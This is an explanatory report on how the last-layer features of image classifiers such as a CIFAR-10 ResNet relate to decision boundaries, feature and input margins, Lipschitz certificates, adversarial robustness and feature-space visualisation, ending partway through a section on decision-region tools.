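# What the Learned Features of an Image Classifier Reveal About Its Decision Boundary and Robustness

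## A classifier's decision boundary, in images and in features

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. Almost all of the chain turns the image into a short list of numbers, called features. The last step turns the features into a score for each class, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score.

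The decision boundary between two classes consists of the images on which their scores tie for highest. If a photograph is close to the boundary, a tiny change to its pixels can change its label, and sometimes the change is too small for a person to notice. Robustness therefore depends on the distance to the boundary, which is extremely hard to compute for a deep network. The boundary can also be described in terms of the network's features, and the distance to it can then be computed with a subtraction and a division. This would be a convenient way to estimate robustness if distance in features were a guide to distance in pixels.

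### One image through a small network

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. Each image is then a point in 3,072-dimensional space.

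*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) describes several residual networks (ResNets) for this dataset. The smallest, with 20 layers and about 270,000 weights, is a suitable example. Suppose its input is an image of a cat. The first layer has 16 filters, each a 3 × 3 window of weights that slides across the image. At every position, the layer multiplies the pixel values under the window by the weights and adds up the products. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces any negative result with zero. The output is 16 grids of numbers, one per filter, each 32 × 32.

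Eighteen more convolutional layers follow, each working on the grids from the layer before. After every two layers, a shortcut adds back the grids that entered the pair, which makes deep networks easier to train. The grids shrink from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 to 8 × 8, while their number grows from 16 to 32 to 64. At the end, the network averages each of the 64 grids into one number.

Those 64 numbers are the last-layer features of the cat image. Nobody chose what they should measure; training settled it. The part of the network that produces them is the feature map, written h, so that h(x) is the list of features of image x. (Papers on CNNs also use "feature map" for the grids in the middle of the network, which is a different thing.)

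The last layer is the linear head. It gives each class k a score, or logit, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

f_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k

Here w_k is a list of 64 weights for class k, and b_k is the constant. With ten classes, the head has 650 parameters, about a quarter of one percent of the network's total. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Most networks also pass the logits through a softmax, a formula that turns them into probabilities summing to 1. As Yousefzadeh (2022) points out in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, the softmax never changes which class comes first, so anyone studying the boundary can drop it.

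### The boundary among images and among features

For two classes i and j, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary among images as the set of points where the two logits are equal:

B_ij = { x : f_i(x) = f_j(x) }

Yousefzadeh adds the condition that no third class scores higher. This version is better because a tie between lower-scoring classes doesn't affect which label the classifier assigns.

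Among features the same tie has a much simpler shape. Write z for any point in the 64-dimensional feature space. Classes i and j tie where w_i · z + b_i = w_j · z + b_j, or, rearranged, where

(w_i − w_j) · z + (b_i − b_j) = 0

This is one linear equation, and its solutions form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, like a straight line in a plane. For an image that the network labels "cat", nine such surfaces are relevant, one for each of the other classes.

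An image x lies on the boundary among images exactly when h(x) lies on the boundary among features, because both mean that the same two logits tie. The feature map h is nonlinear, so the boundary among images can curve even though the boundary among features is flat. Yousefzadeh notes that many images share the same features, which the averaging step alone guarantees, so h has no inverse that could convert a distance in one space into a distance in the other.

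### Feature margin and logit margin

The distance to a flat surface has a closed formula, and it is easy to derive. Suppose the image is in class i, ahead of class j by the gap f_i(x) − f_j(x). Starting from h(x), the gap closes fastest in the direction w_j − w_i, and every unit of movement that way takes ||w_i − w_j|| off it, where the double bars mean ordinary length. The boundary with class j therefore lies at a distance of

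(f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ||w_i − w_j||

The feature margin is the smallest of these distances over all the rival classes. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) also gives the formula for other ways of measuring length (norms), where the denominator uses the corresponding dual norm.

The logit margin is simpler still. It is the highest logit minus the second highest:

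d_out(x) = f_i(x) − max over j ≠ i of f_j(x)

The logit margin and the feature margin can depend on different classes, though people often treat the two as interchangeable. In an invented network with only two features and three classes, an image has features (4, 1) and logits of 13 for cat, 5 for dog and 3 for frog. The logit margin is 13 − 5 = 8, with dog as the runner-up. The weights for cat and dog differ by (3, −4), a vector of length 5, so the boundary with dog is 8/5 = 1.6 away. The weights for cat and frog differ by (6, 8), a vector of length 10, so the boundary with frog is 10/10 = 1 away. The feature margin is therefore 1, and the nearest boundary is with frog, the class with the third-highest logit.

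This cannot happen if the weight vectors of all classes are equally far apart, because the feature margin is then the logit margin divided by the constant distance C = ||w_i − w_j||. Ngnawé and colleagues rely on this assumption when they use the logit margin as a stand-in. Anyone with the trained head's weights can check whether it holds.

Last-layer features in networks like this one are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. The nearest point on the hyperplane may have negative coordinates, which no image could produce, so Yousefzadeh searches only among non-negative points. The resulting distance is at least as large as the closed-form distance, and a single division is no longer enough to compute it. But the search is a convex optimisation problem, which standard algorithms solve reliably, so the distance is still exact.

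### Input margin and adversarial images

The input margin is the corresponding distance among images, the size of the smallest change δ that alters the predicted class:

d_in(x) = min { ||δ|| : x + δ and x have different predicted classes }

It is also called the minimum distortion or the robust radius. Its value depends on how the size of a change is measured, most often by the l2 norm or the l-infinity norm. The l2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l-infinity norm of about 0.03 and an l2 norm of about 1.7. Changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms. The first change is far smaller in the l-infinity norm but larger in the l2 norm, so "the smallest change" is ambiguous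 unless the norm is specified. Both norms are stand-ins for what a person would notice, which *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) describes as subjective.

An adversarial image is an image changed slightly in order to change the predicted class. Random noise of the same size usually doesn't change the predicted class. An adversarial change is a worst case, which an algorithm (an attack) finds by searching for a direction in which the boundary is near. Some attacks look for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, however large it is. Others work within a perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the most common budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, which allows each pixel value to change by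 up to 8 steps on the original scale of 0 to 255.

A vulnerable image is an unaltered image near the decision boundary, with an input margin below the budget. An attacker alters it to make an adversarial image, which usually lies just across the boundary.

Robust accuracy is, in principle, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and continues to label correctly under every change within the budget. Each image either passes or fails, so one that barely passes counts as much as one far from any boundary. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) also describes a measure without a budget, the average input margin over the data.

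Ordinary training tends to produce networks with good accuracy and very low robust accuracy. The usual remedy is adversarial training. Training in general adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Adversarial training puts a second problem inside that one:

minimise over the weights: the average over training images of [ the largest loss that any change within the budget can cause ]

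In practice, training alternates between the two problems. An attack perturbs a batch of training images to raise the current network's loss, the training algorithm updates the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images, and the attack then starts again on the updated network. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, this can take up to fifty times as much computation as standard training.

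### Why input margins are estimates

The input margin is easy to compute for a classifier with no hidden layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that for a two-class linear classifier the distance from an image to the boundary is exactly a normalised margin, the score divided by the length of the weight vector. This is the feature-space formula with pixels in place of features, so the difficulty in deeper networks comes entirely from h.

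Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero. If we fix which ReLUs do which, the network becomes a linear function, for which the nearest boundary point is easy to find. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n such patterns, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that a naive solver has to go through all of them in the worst case. The 20-layer network above applies a ReLU to about 188,000 values per image.

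A cleverer algorithm might avoid the enumeration, but Katz and colleagues proved that no method can be fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle (3-SAT) is a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three statements be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

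y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

This gives 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, so its output equals the number of clauses only for inputs that solve the puzzle. A fast general method for deciding whether a ReLU network can reach a given output would therefore be a fast method for 3-SAT, and none is known. Approximating the answer is also hard, at least for the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that, again unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons.

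These theorems describe the worst case, and particular networks can be easier to analyze. Formal verification tools can prove properties of real networks, but they usually check only whether any change up to a given size alters the label of a given image. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on a contest in which a tool must either prove that no such change exists or find one before time runs out. One of the contest's benchmarks uses two ResNets for CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart to CIFAR-10, and allows 100 seconds per image. Finding the margin itself would require repeating the check, narrowing the size limit each time.

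Researchers mostly estimate input margins with attacks. An attack typically follows the gradient, which indicates how each pixel value should change to raise the loss, until the label flips. The distance from the original image to the altered one is an upper bound on the input margin, which may be much smaller if the search missed a nearer crossing. Salvatore and colleagues note that measured robust accuracy is also an upper bound, since a stronger attack may succeed where the known ones failed. Weng and colleagues compute certified lower bounds on the margin, radii within which no change can alter the label. The true margin lies between the two bounds. When a study compares feature margins with input margins, the feature margins are therefore exact, while the input margins generally come from an attack and can only be overestimates, which make images look safer than they are.

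### Two senses of "feature", and three views

In this report, "features" without qualification means last-layer features, the 64 numbers that one particular network computes. The literature also uses the word for patterns in the images themselves, such as a texture or the shape of an ear, that help tell classes apart whether or not any network has learned them. Modas calls these the features existing in the data. Some researchers attribute adversarial weakness to patterns of this kind that predict the label well but that a small change can erase.

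Views differ on how much an image's distance from the flat boundaries in feature space reveals about its distance from the boundary in image space. Yousefzadeh holds that adversarial images lie recognisably close to the boundary in feature space, so that measuring distance there can detect them. The opposing view is that distance in feature space can mislead, because an image can be far from every flat boundary there while a few imperceptible pixel changes would move it into another class. Ngnawé and colleagues argue that the answer depends on how the network was trained, since many adversarially trained networks come close to margin consistency. A network is margin consistent if ranking images by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin.

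## How a distance between features relates to a distance between images

An image lies on the boundary exactly when its features do, so the features determine which side the image is on, but they may not preserve distances. Both points are common to all three views. The feature map stretches some changes to an image and shrinks others, by amounts that vary from image to image, so the feature margin alone doesn't determine the input margin.

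### A lower bound from the Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how much a function's output can move per unit of movement in its input. In the definition that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, h has Lipschitz constant L if every pair of images u and v satisfies

||h(u) − h(v)|| ≤ L ||u − v||

Lengths here are in the l2 norm. Now suppose that a change δ moves image x across the boundary. The features have to travel at least as far as the nearest hyperplane, which is the feature margin, and they can travel at most L ||δ||. This applies to every label-changing δ, including the smallest, so

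input margin ≥ feature margin / L

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this bound to compute certified radii, or certificates. They also gave a version for the logits, which divides the logit margin by √2 times the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The factor of √2 appears because the leading logit can fall while another rises. Once L is known, computing either certificate takes a single pass through the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so if the network is wrong about an image, it stays wrong throughout the radius.

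L is hard to find. The usual method multiplies the constants of the layers. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, which is the most it can lengthen any vector. A ReLU's constant is 1, and a shortcut adds 1 to the constant of the layers it skips. In the 20-layer ResNet, eighteen layers form nine pairs with shortcuts. If each pair had a constant of 2, its shortcut would raise that to 3, and the product over the nine pairs would be 3^9 = 19,683. The true constant is usually much smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. Any valid upper bound on L gives a valid certificate, but a bound in the thousands certifies only a tiny distance. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, call such bounds vacuous for standard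 pretrained networks and use local estimates of L to detect adversarial images instead.

The size of L means little by itself. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) notes that rescaling a classifier's scores changes their Lipschitz constant without changing any prediction. Features can be rescaled in a similar way. Multiplying every feature by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten leaves the logits unchanged. L and every feature margin become ten times as large, so the ratio in the bound stays the same. Feature margins from different networks therefore can't be compared directly.

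### An estimate from the Jacobian

L describes the worst stretching anywhere. The stretching at one particular image is in the Jacobian of h, written J. This is a table with one row per feature and one column per pixel value, so it is 64 × 3,072 for the ResNet. Each entry is the rate at which one feature changes as one pixel value changes. A small change δ moves the features by approximately Jδ, and the gap between the scores of classes i and j changes by

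(w_i − w_j) · Jδ = (J^T (w_i − w_j)) · δ

J^T is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The vector J^T (w_i − w_j) has one number per pixel value and is the gradient of the score gap. The gap closes fastest when the image moves directly against this gradient, and the rate is the gradient's length. Dividing the gap by the rate gives

input margin ≈ (f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ||J^T (w_i − w_j)||

with j as the rival class for which the result is smallest. (For l-infinity changes, the denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute values.)

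The distance to the boundary in feature space has the same numerator as the estimated input margin, but its denominator is ||w_i − w_j||. The estimate's denominator divided by this one is the local stretch, the rate at which the features approach the boundary when the image changes in the most damaging direction. So the estimated input margin is the feature-space distance divided by the local stretch. L is at least as large as the local stretch at every image, so the estimate is never below the Lipschitz bound.

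In a ReLU network the estimate is exact if no ReLU switches on or off within that distance of the image. Otherwise it can be too high or too low. For example, the network may be flat at the image and steep a little further away, which is why Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that the gradient at a point gives a false sense of security. A guarantee needs the local Lipschitz constant, the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of the image, which is hard to compute.

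They estimated how much each simplification loosens the bound on a small convolutional network with ordinary training. Multiplying the layers' constants overstated the network's true constant by a factor of about 40. Using one constant for all images, rather than a local one for each, loosened the bound by a further factor of 1.13. The distances at which an attack succeeded were still 1.82 times as large as certificates from local constants would have been. These figures are rough because the true constants and the true input margins were both unknown.

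The nearest boundary point in feature space may also correspond to no image. It may have negative coordinates, as Yousefzadeh pointed out, or combine features that never occur together. The features must then reach the boundary at a more distant point, so the input margin is larger than the feature margin suggests. Even if some image does produce the nearest point, that image may be a different photograph, far from the original in pixels.

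Ngnawé and colleagues propose a condition under which these problems disappear. Near an image x, the feature map should preserve distances up to a scaling factor κ, at least in directions perpendicular to the boundary:

||x − x'|| = κ ||h(x) − h(x')||

The nearest boundary image x' then has the same features as the nearest boundary point. The restriction to certain directions is necessary because a map from 3,072 numbers to 64 must ignore most directions. Feature margins rank images correctly only if κ is also the same for every image.

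### Two images in the wrong order

In an invented example where it isn't, images A and B have the same label and the same nearest rival class, and the two classes' weight vectors are 2 apart. The network has L = 20, and the Jacobian estimates are exact.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 4 | 2 |
| Feature margin (gap / 2) | 2 | 1 |
| Length of the gap's gradient | 40 | 4 |
| Input margin (gap / gradient length) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
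| Lipschitz bound (feature margin / 20) | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A is twice as far from the boundary as B in feature space but only one-fifth as far in image space, because the local stretch is 20 at A and 2 at B. With a perturbation budget of 0.2, A is vulnerable and B is not, so judging vulnerability by feature margin would wrongly single out B.

Both Lipschitz bounds hold. A's equals its true input margin, while B's is only a tenth of its true input margin. But the bounds rank the images in the wrong order, because dividing every feature margin by the same L preserves the ranking by feature margin. The bound sets a minimum for each input margin but no maximum.

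To guarantee that feature margins put images in the same order as input margins, we also need a lower limit on the stretching. Suppose that, wherever an image is, some small change moves its features towards the boundary at a rate of at least ℓ. Then the input margin is at most the feature margin divided by ℓ, and two images are certain to be in the right order if their feature margins differ by more than a factor of L/ℓ. In the example, L/ℓ is at least 20/2 = 10, but the feature margins differ only by a factor of 2, so the order is not guaranteed. Ngnawé and colleagues likewise point out, for logit margins, that a Lipschitz feature map does not imply margin consistency. They also studied empirically how often trained networks reverse the order.

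Brau and colleagues give a real example of a large margin that offers little protection. They moved a CIFAR-10 image towards the decision boundary of a 56-layer ResNet and tracked the logit margin, which fell from 10.2 to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A second network, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a logit margin of only about 0.34 by the √2 formula. The second network's margin was about thirty times smaller than the ResNet's, but its guaranteed distance was more than three times the distance at which the ResNet failed.

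In one special case the certificate equals the input margin. Let F be the difference between the scores of two classes. If the gradient of F has length exactly 1 throughout a region around the boundary, then F is the distance to the boundary there, positive on one side and negative on the other. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to have this property. Von Berg and colleagues show that almost any two-class classifier could use this signed distance as its score without changing its predictions. But computing it for an existing network means computing the input margins, which is the original problem.

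### Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant

Tsuzuku and colleagues also changed the training to make the certificates larger. The user chooses a target radius c. At each training step, the method calculates L for the whole network from the current weights and adds √2 · c · L to every logit except that of the correct class. The loss is then low only if the correct class leads by enough to certify the radius c. Updating L takes about as much computation as adding one image to each training batch. If c is very large, the best solution is a function that gives every image the same scores, which is perfectly stable but can't tell classes apart.

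On the small network, this training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median distance of 0.97 at which attacks had succeeded on the ordinary version. The certificates also moved much closer to the attack distances. On the ordinary network, the median attack distance was about 80 times the median certificate, while after the new training the median ratio was 1.72. This should leave much less room for reversals in the ranking, though the ranking depends on how much the ratio varies between images, which a median doesn't measure.

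The results on a larger network were more modest. For SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, ordinary accuracy fell from 98.31% to 96.38%. Accuracy under an attack with an l2 budget of 0.5 rose from 20.98% to 55.11%. More than half of the test images had certificates above 0.029. Raising this figure to 0.08 required changing the layers and lowered accuracy to 86%.

Most later work fixes the constant in advance, usually at 1, mainly by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. A chain of such layers can't increase distances, and because no layer shrinks them either, the product of the layers' constants is close to the chain's true constant. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to obtain orthogonal weights. A penalty in the loss can make the weight matrices approximately orthogonal. A formula can turn unrestricted parameters into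 orthogonal weights. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θ^T is orthogonal for any square matrix θ, so training can adjust θ freely. The training algorithm can also restrict its steps so that the weights always stay orthogonal.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't make a network robust by itself, since its margins can still be close to zero. Training therefore also uses losses that push the correct class's score above the next highest by about √2 times the target radius.

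Convolutions are hard to use in this scheme. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) proved in *LipNeXt* that a convolution on a single grid with wraparound edges preserves all distances only if exactly one weight in its window is nonzero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the grid and perhaps flips its sign. Their network therefore has no learned convolutions. It combines shifts with orthogonal matrices and, instead of using ReLUs, takes the absolute value of some of its numbers.

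### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly with a certificate at least as large as a given radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier designs, including Cayley Large (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) and BRONet (Lai and colleagues, 2025). All figures are percentages, and the radii are in the l2 norm.

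| Network | Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large | CIFAR-10 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights, extra generated images | CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
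| LipNeXt, 512 million weights, extra generated images | CIFAR-100 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt with two billion weights reached 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% and 22.4%.

These radii are small. An l2 radius of 36/255 is about 0.14, while the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows l2 changes of up to 1.7. If an attacker can change every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image, a certificate of 36/255 guarantees the label only against changes of up to about 0.65 of a step per value on the 0-to-255 scale. Adversarial training has reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the much larger l-infinity budget of 8/255, but that accuracy was measured using attacks, and a stronger attack could lower it.

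The best CIFAR-10 result no longer seems to require giving up ordinary accuracy. The LipNeXt model behind it gets 92.7% of the test images right, compared with about 91% for the 20-layer ResNet in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, but it has about 1,900 times as many weights and needed generated images as well. There is also a trade-off between performance at different radii. A 2022 design called AOL has an ordinary accuracy of only 71.6%, but without extra data it beats LipNeXt at a radius of 108/255, with 49.0%.

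Comparisons that change only the training method isolate the effect on accuracy better. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) compares a small network trained with and without a Lipschitz term in its loss. The term lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.66 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.12 on MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes a method that replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions to tighten the local Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-100, the share of images that a verifier could prove robust to perturbations of up to 2/255 rose from 1.8% to 25.5%. Ordinary accuracy fell from 53.28% to 43.5%, and accuracy under attack fell from 36.41% to 32.11%. In this case the method made robustness easier to prove but left the network slightly less resistant to the attacks.

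Certificates can also fail because the bound is proved for exact numbers, while real networks round at every step. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program, whose proof assumed a network without rounding. An adversary who controls the weights could exploit this to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray's method accounts for rounding in both the network and the certification program, and still takes only milliseconds per image. Another error can come from a common way of calculating a layer's constant, which approaches the true value from below. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping the calculation early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

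## The case that the feature space shows the boundary

Uneven stretching can make feature margins rank images wrongly, but we can't infer from this alone how misleading the margins are in a trained network. Yousefzadeh gives good reasons to study the boundary in feature space, arguing that the network separates the classes in the last layer of features, that this layer usually has fewer dimensions than the other hidden layers, and that its boundaries allow exact calculations.

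Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how much two images differ in content. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, points out that changing the background behind a cat, or moving the cat within the picture, changes the pixels a great deal, but the picture still shows a cat. If the features ignore such changes, distance in feature space should better indicate how close an image is to belonging to another class.

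### The nearest boundary to one cat

Yousefzadeh tested this on a trained copy of the 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, with its 64 features. For an image x in class i and a rival class j, the nearest boundary point z is the solution to this problem:

minimise ||z − h(x)||², subject to

- w_i · z + b_i = w_j · z + b_j
- w_i · z + b_i ≥ w_k · z + b_k for every other class k
- no coordinate of z is negative

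Because this problem is convex, the resulting distances are exact.

The first test image is a cat, which the network labels correctly. Its distances to the nine boundaries are:

| Rival class | Distance in feature space |
|---|---|
| Bird | 2.546 |
| Dog | 2.629 |
| Frog | 2.711 |
| Deer | 3.087 |
| Automobile | 3.266 |
| Ship | 3.494 |
| Airplane | 3.498 |
| Horse | 3.805 |
| Truck | 3.849 |

The four nearest rivals are all animals, although the horse is further away than the ship.

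The classifier will always label an image "cat" if its features lie within 2.546 of this cat's features. The ball of this radius contains the features of 437 training images and 69 other test images, so the guarantee covers many real photographs, though the label may be wrong for some. Similar balls around other images often overlap. About 47% of test images have at least one other image in their ball, the average ball contains about 297 others, and the fullest contains 4,791. More than 68% of test images lie inside the ball of some training image.

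### The convex hull of the training set

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A test image inside the hull of the training set would be a blend of training images. For an image outside it, the network has to extrapolate. Finding the point of the hull nearest to such an image is another convex problem, with one weight for each of the 50,000 training images.

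In the 2021 paper, Yousefzadeh found that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull, both in image space and in the 64-dimensional feature space. But in feature space, most are only slightly outside. The cat is 0.508 from the hull, a fifth of its distance to the bird boundary, and Yousefzadeh reports that 78.3% of test images are nearer to the hull than to the boundary.

The nearest hull points also reflect the classes much better in feature space than in image space. In feature space, the training images with the most weight in the cat's nearest hull point are all cats. In image space, the four with the most weight are a cat, an automobile, a deer and a dog. Over the whole test set, 78% of the contributing training images in feature space have the same label as the test image, compared with only 27% in image space. Moving every test image to its nearest hull point leaves the network's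 accuracy unchanged in feature space but lowers it from over 90% to 33% in image space.

Some of this is expected, because training adjusts the features until a linear head can separate the classes. But separating them only requires the training images to be on the right side of each boundary. The hull comparison also shows that most unfamiliar images are close to the training images and well away from the boundaries.

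### A bird on wires and an adversarial image

The remaining 21.7% of test images are closer to a boundary than to the hull. One of them, number 732, shows a bird with parallel wires above and below it. The image's features are 0.3745 from the nearest boundary and 2.143 from the hull. The training set has 5,000 bird images, but none with wires like these.

Yousefzadeh edited the wires out of the bird picture, which moved its features by 5.21, more than the distance from the first cat to any of its boundaries. The edited image is 1.225 from the nearest boundary (with airplane) and 0.605 from the hull. Subtracting the hull distance from the boundary distance gives a score that is lower for more ambiguous images. Removing the wires raises the bird's score from −1.77 to 0.62, while the cat's is 2.04. Most of the images that are ambiguous by this measure were also hard for people in earlier experiments,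 which recorded errors and response times. This is good evidence that closeness to a boundary in feature space can reflect a real property of an image.

The study also includes adversarial images, and for every test image, the adversarial version was closer to a boundary than any unaltered training or test image. The second test image, for example, is 2.494 from the nearest boundary, but an adversarial version that the network labels "airplane" is only 0.0001 away. One of the attacks was DeepFool, which looks for a minimal change and so tends to stop just past the boundary. Yousefzadeh accepts that an attacker might design adversarial images that are far from the boundary, so these results don't show whether the method can detect adversarial images in general.

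The 2.494 matters more for robustness, because the original image was almost as far from the boundary as the cat and an attack still changed its label. The feature margin identified the adversarial image once it existed but did not show beforehand that the original was vulnerable.

### The arrangement is reversed among pixels

Yousefzadeh states that the arrangement is reversed in image space, where the boundary is usually very close to an ordinary image and the hull is far away. A change that is hard to see can move an image across the boundary, but moving it to the hull visibly alters the object in it.

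In the 2021 paper, Yousefzadeh found that two CIFAR-10 training images, with pixel values from 0 to 255, are on average 4,838 apart in the l2 norm and that the closest pair is 701 apart. An attacker with the usual budget of 8 steps per value can move an image at most about 443. The attacker therefore can't turn one training image into another, but can often change the label the classifier assigns.

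If ordinary images are far from the boundary in feature space but close to it in image space, a large feature margin is not evidence of a large input margin. The feature map must turn some small pixel changes into feature changes large enough to reach a boundary. We also can't dismiss pixel space as less meaningful. As Yousefzadeh argues in the earlier paper, pixels are the network's actual input, and adversarial images are made by changing them. The remaining case is that feature space shows how the network groups images and which ones are ambiguous to it.

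The nearest boundary point in feature space doesn't help an attacker much either. Yousefzadeh found the point on the bird boundary nearest to a cat image in feature space, then searched for an image with exactly those features. The result looked very different from the cat, although much smaller changes are usually enough to change a label. The search problem is not convex, so there may be an image with the same features that is closer to the original.

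*Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* (2019) describes networks in which this search is unnecessary. In an invertible network, each point in feature space corresponds to a single input, so inverting the network converts the nearest boundary point directly into an image. That image may not be the nearest boundary point in input space, because an invertible map can stretch distances unevenly.

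### Reading plots of the features

People often judge a network by looking at a two-dimensional plot of its features, but every such plot loses some information. Yousefzadeh used one that preserves the distance between two chosen images and the distance from each of them to every other point, though it may distort distances among the other points. The plot shows that a straight line between two images in image space becomes a strongly curved path in feature space.

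The most common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep neighbours together instead. For each pair of points, t-SNE turns the distance into the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour:

p(j given i) = exp(−||z_i − z_j||² / 2σ_i²) / [ the sum of the same expression over all points other than i ]

The width σ_i adapts to how crowded the area around point i is. The method uses a different formula to compute a second set of probabilities from distances in the plot, then moves the points until the two sets match as closely as possible. UMAP is designed for the same general purpose.

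*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proved that the gaps in such a plot don't reliably show how far apart the clusters are in the original data. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top of the fraction and every term at the bottom by exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels, so the plot stays the same. For example, suppose the distances are 1 within each of two clusters and 3 between them, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 999 makes the squared distances 1,000 and 1,008, so the distances between clusters are now only 0.4% larger than those within them. Both datasets can produce the same plot, with two clearly separated clusters.

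Thousands of points can't all be nearly the same distance apart in a 64-dimensional space, so the effect can't be this extreme for the last-layer features of a whole test set. Outliers are a more practical concern. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside clusters. An unusual image could therefore look typical in the plot.

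Other methods can't fully avoid the problem. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) shows that, for typical patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points apart grows at least with the logarithm of the number of points, so two dimensions are not enough for a large dataset. Yet *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a review, found that analysts commonly interpret the distances between clusters in these plots even when the method doesn't preserve them.

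An ordinary t-SNE plot also contains no decision boundary. For two classes, this is easy to fix. *Meta Dropout* (2019) uses a plot whose horizontal coordinate is

h(x) · (w_1 − w_2) / ||w_1 − w_2||

and leaves only the vertical coordinate to t-SNE. The boundary becomes a vertical line at −(b_1 − b_2) / ||w_1 − w_2||, and the horizontal distance from a point to this line is its exact distance from the boundary in feature space. With ten classes, however, the differences between the weight vectors can point in up to nine independent directions. Two coordinates are then too few to preserve the distances to all the boundaries.

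### How a tool draws decision regions

Several tools colour the background of the plot to show which class the network would predict at each position. In *DeepVisualInsight*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) describe one that works with last-layer features. They tested it on an 18-layer ResNet with 512 features.

The tool first finds points on the boundary. It takes two training images with different predicted classes, blends them pixel by pixel, and adjusts the proportions until the two highest scores are nearly equal. For CIFAR-10, it makes about 5,000 of these blends and computes their features.

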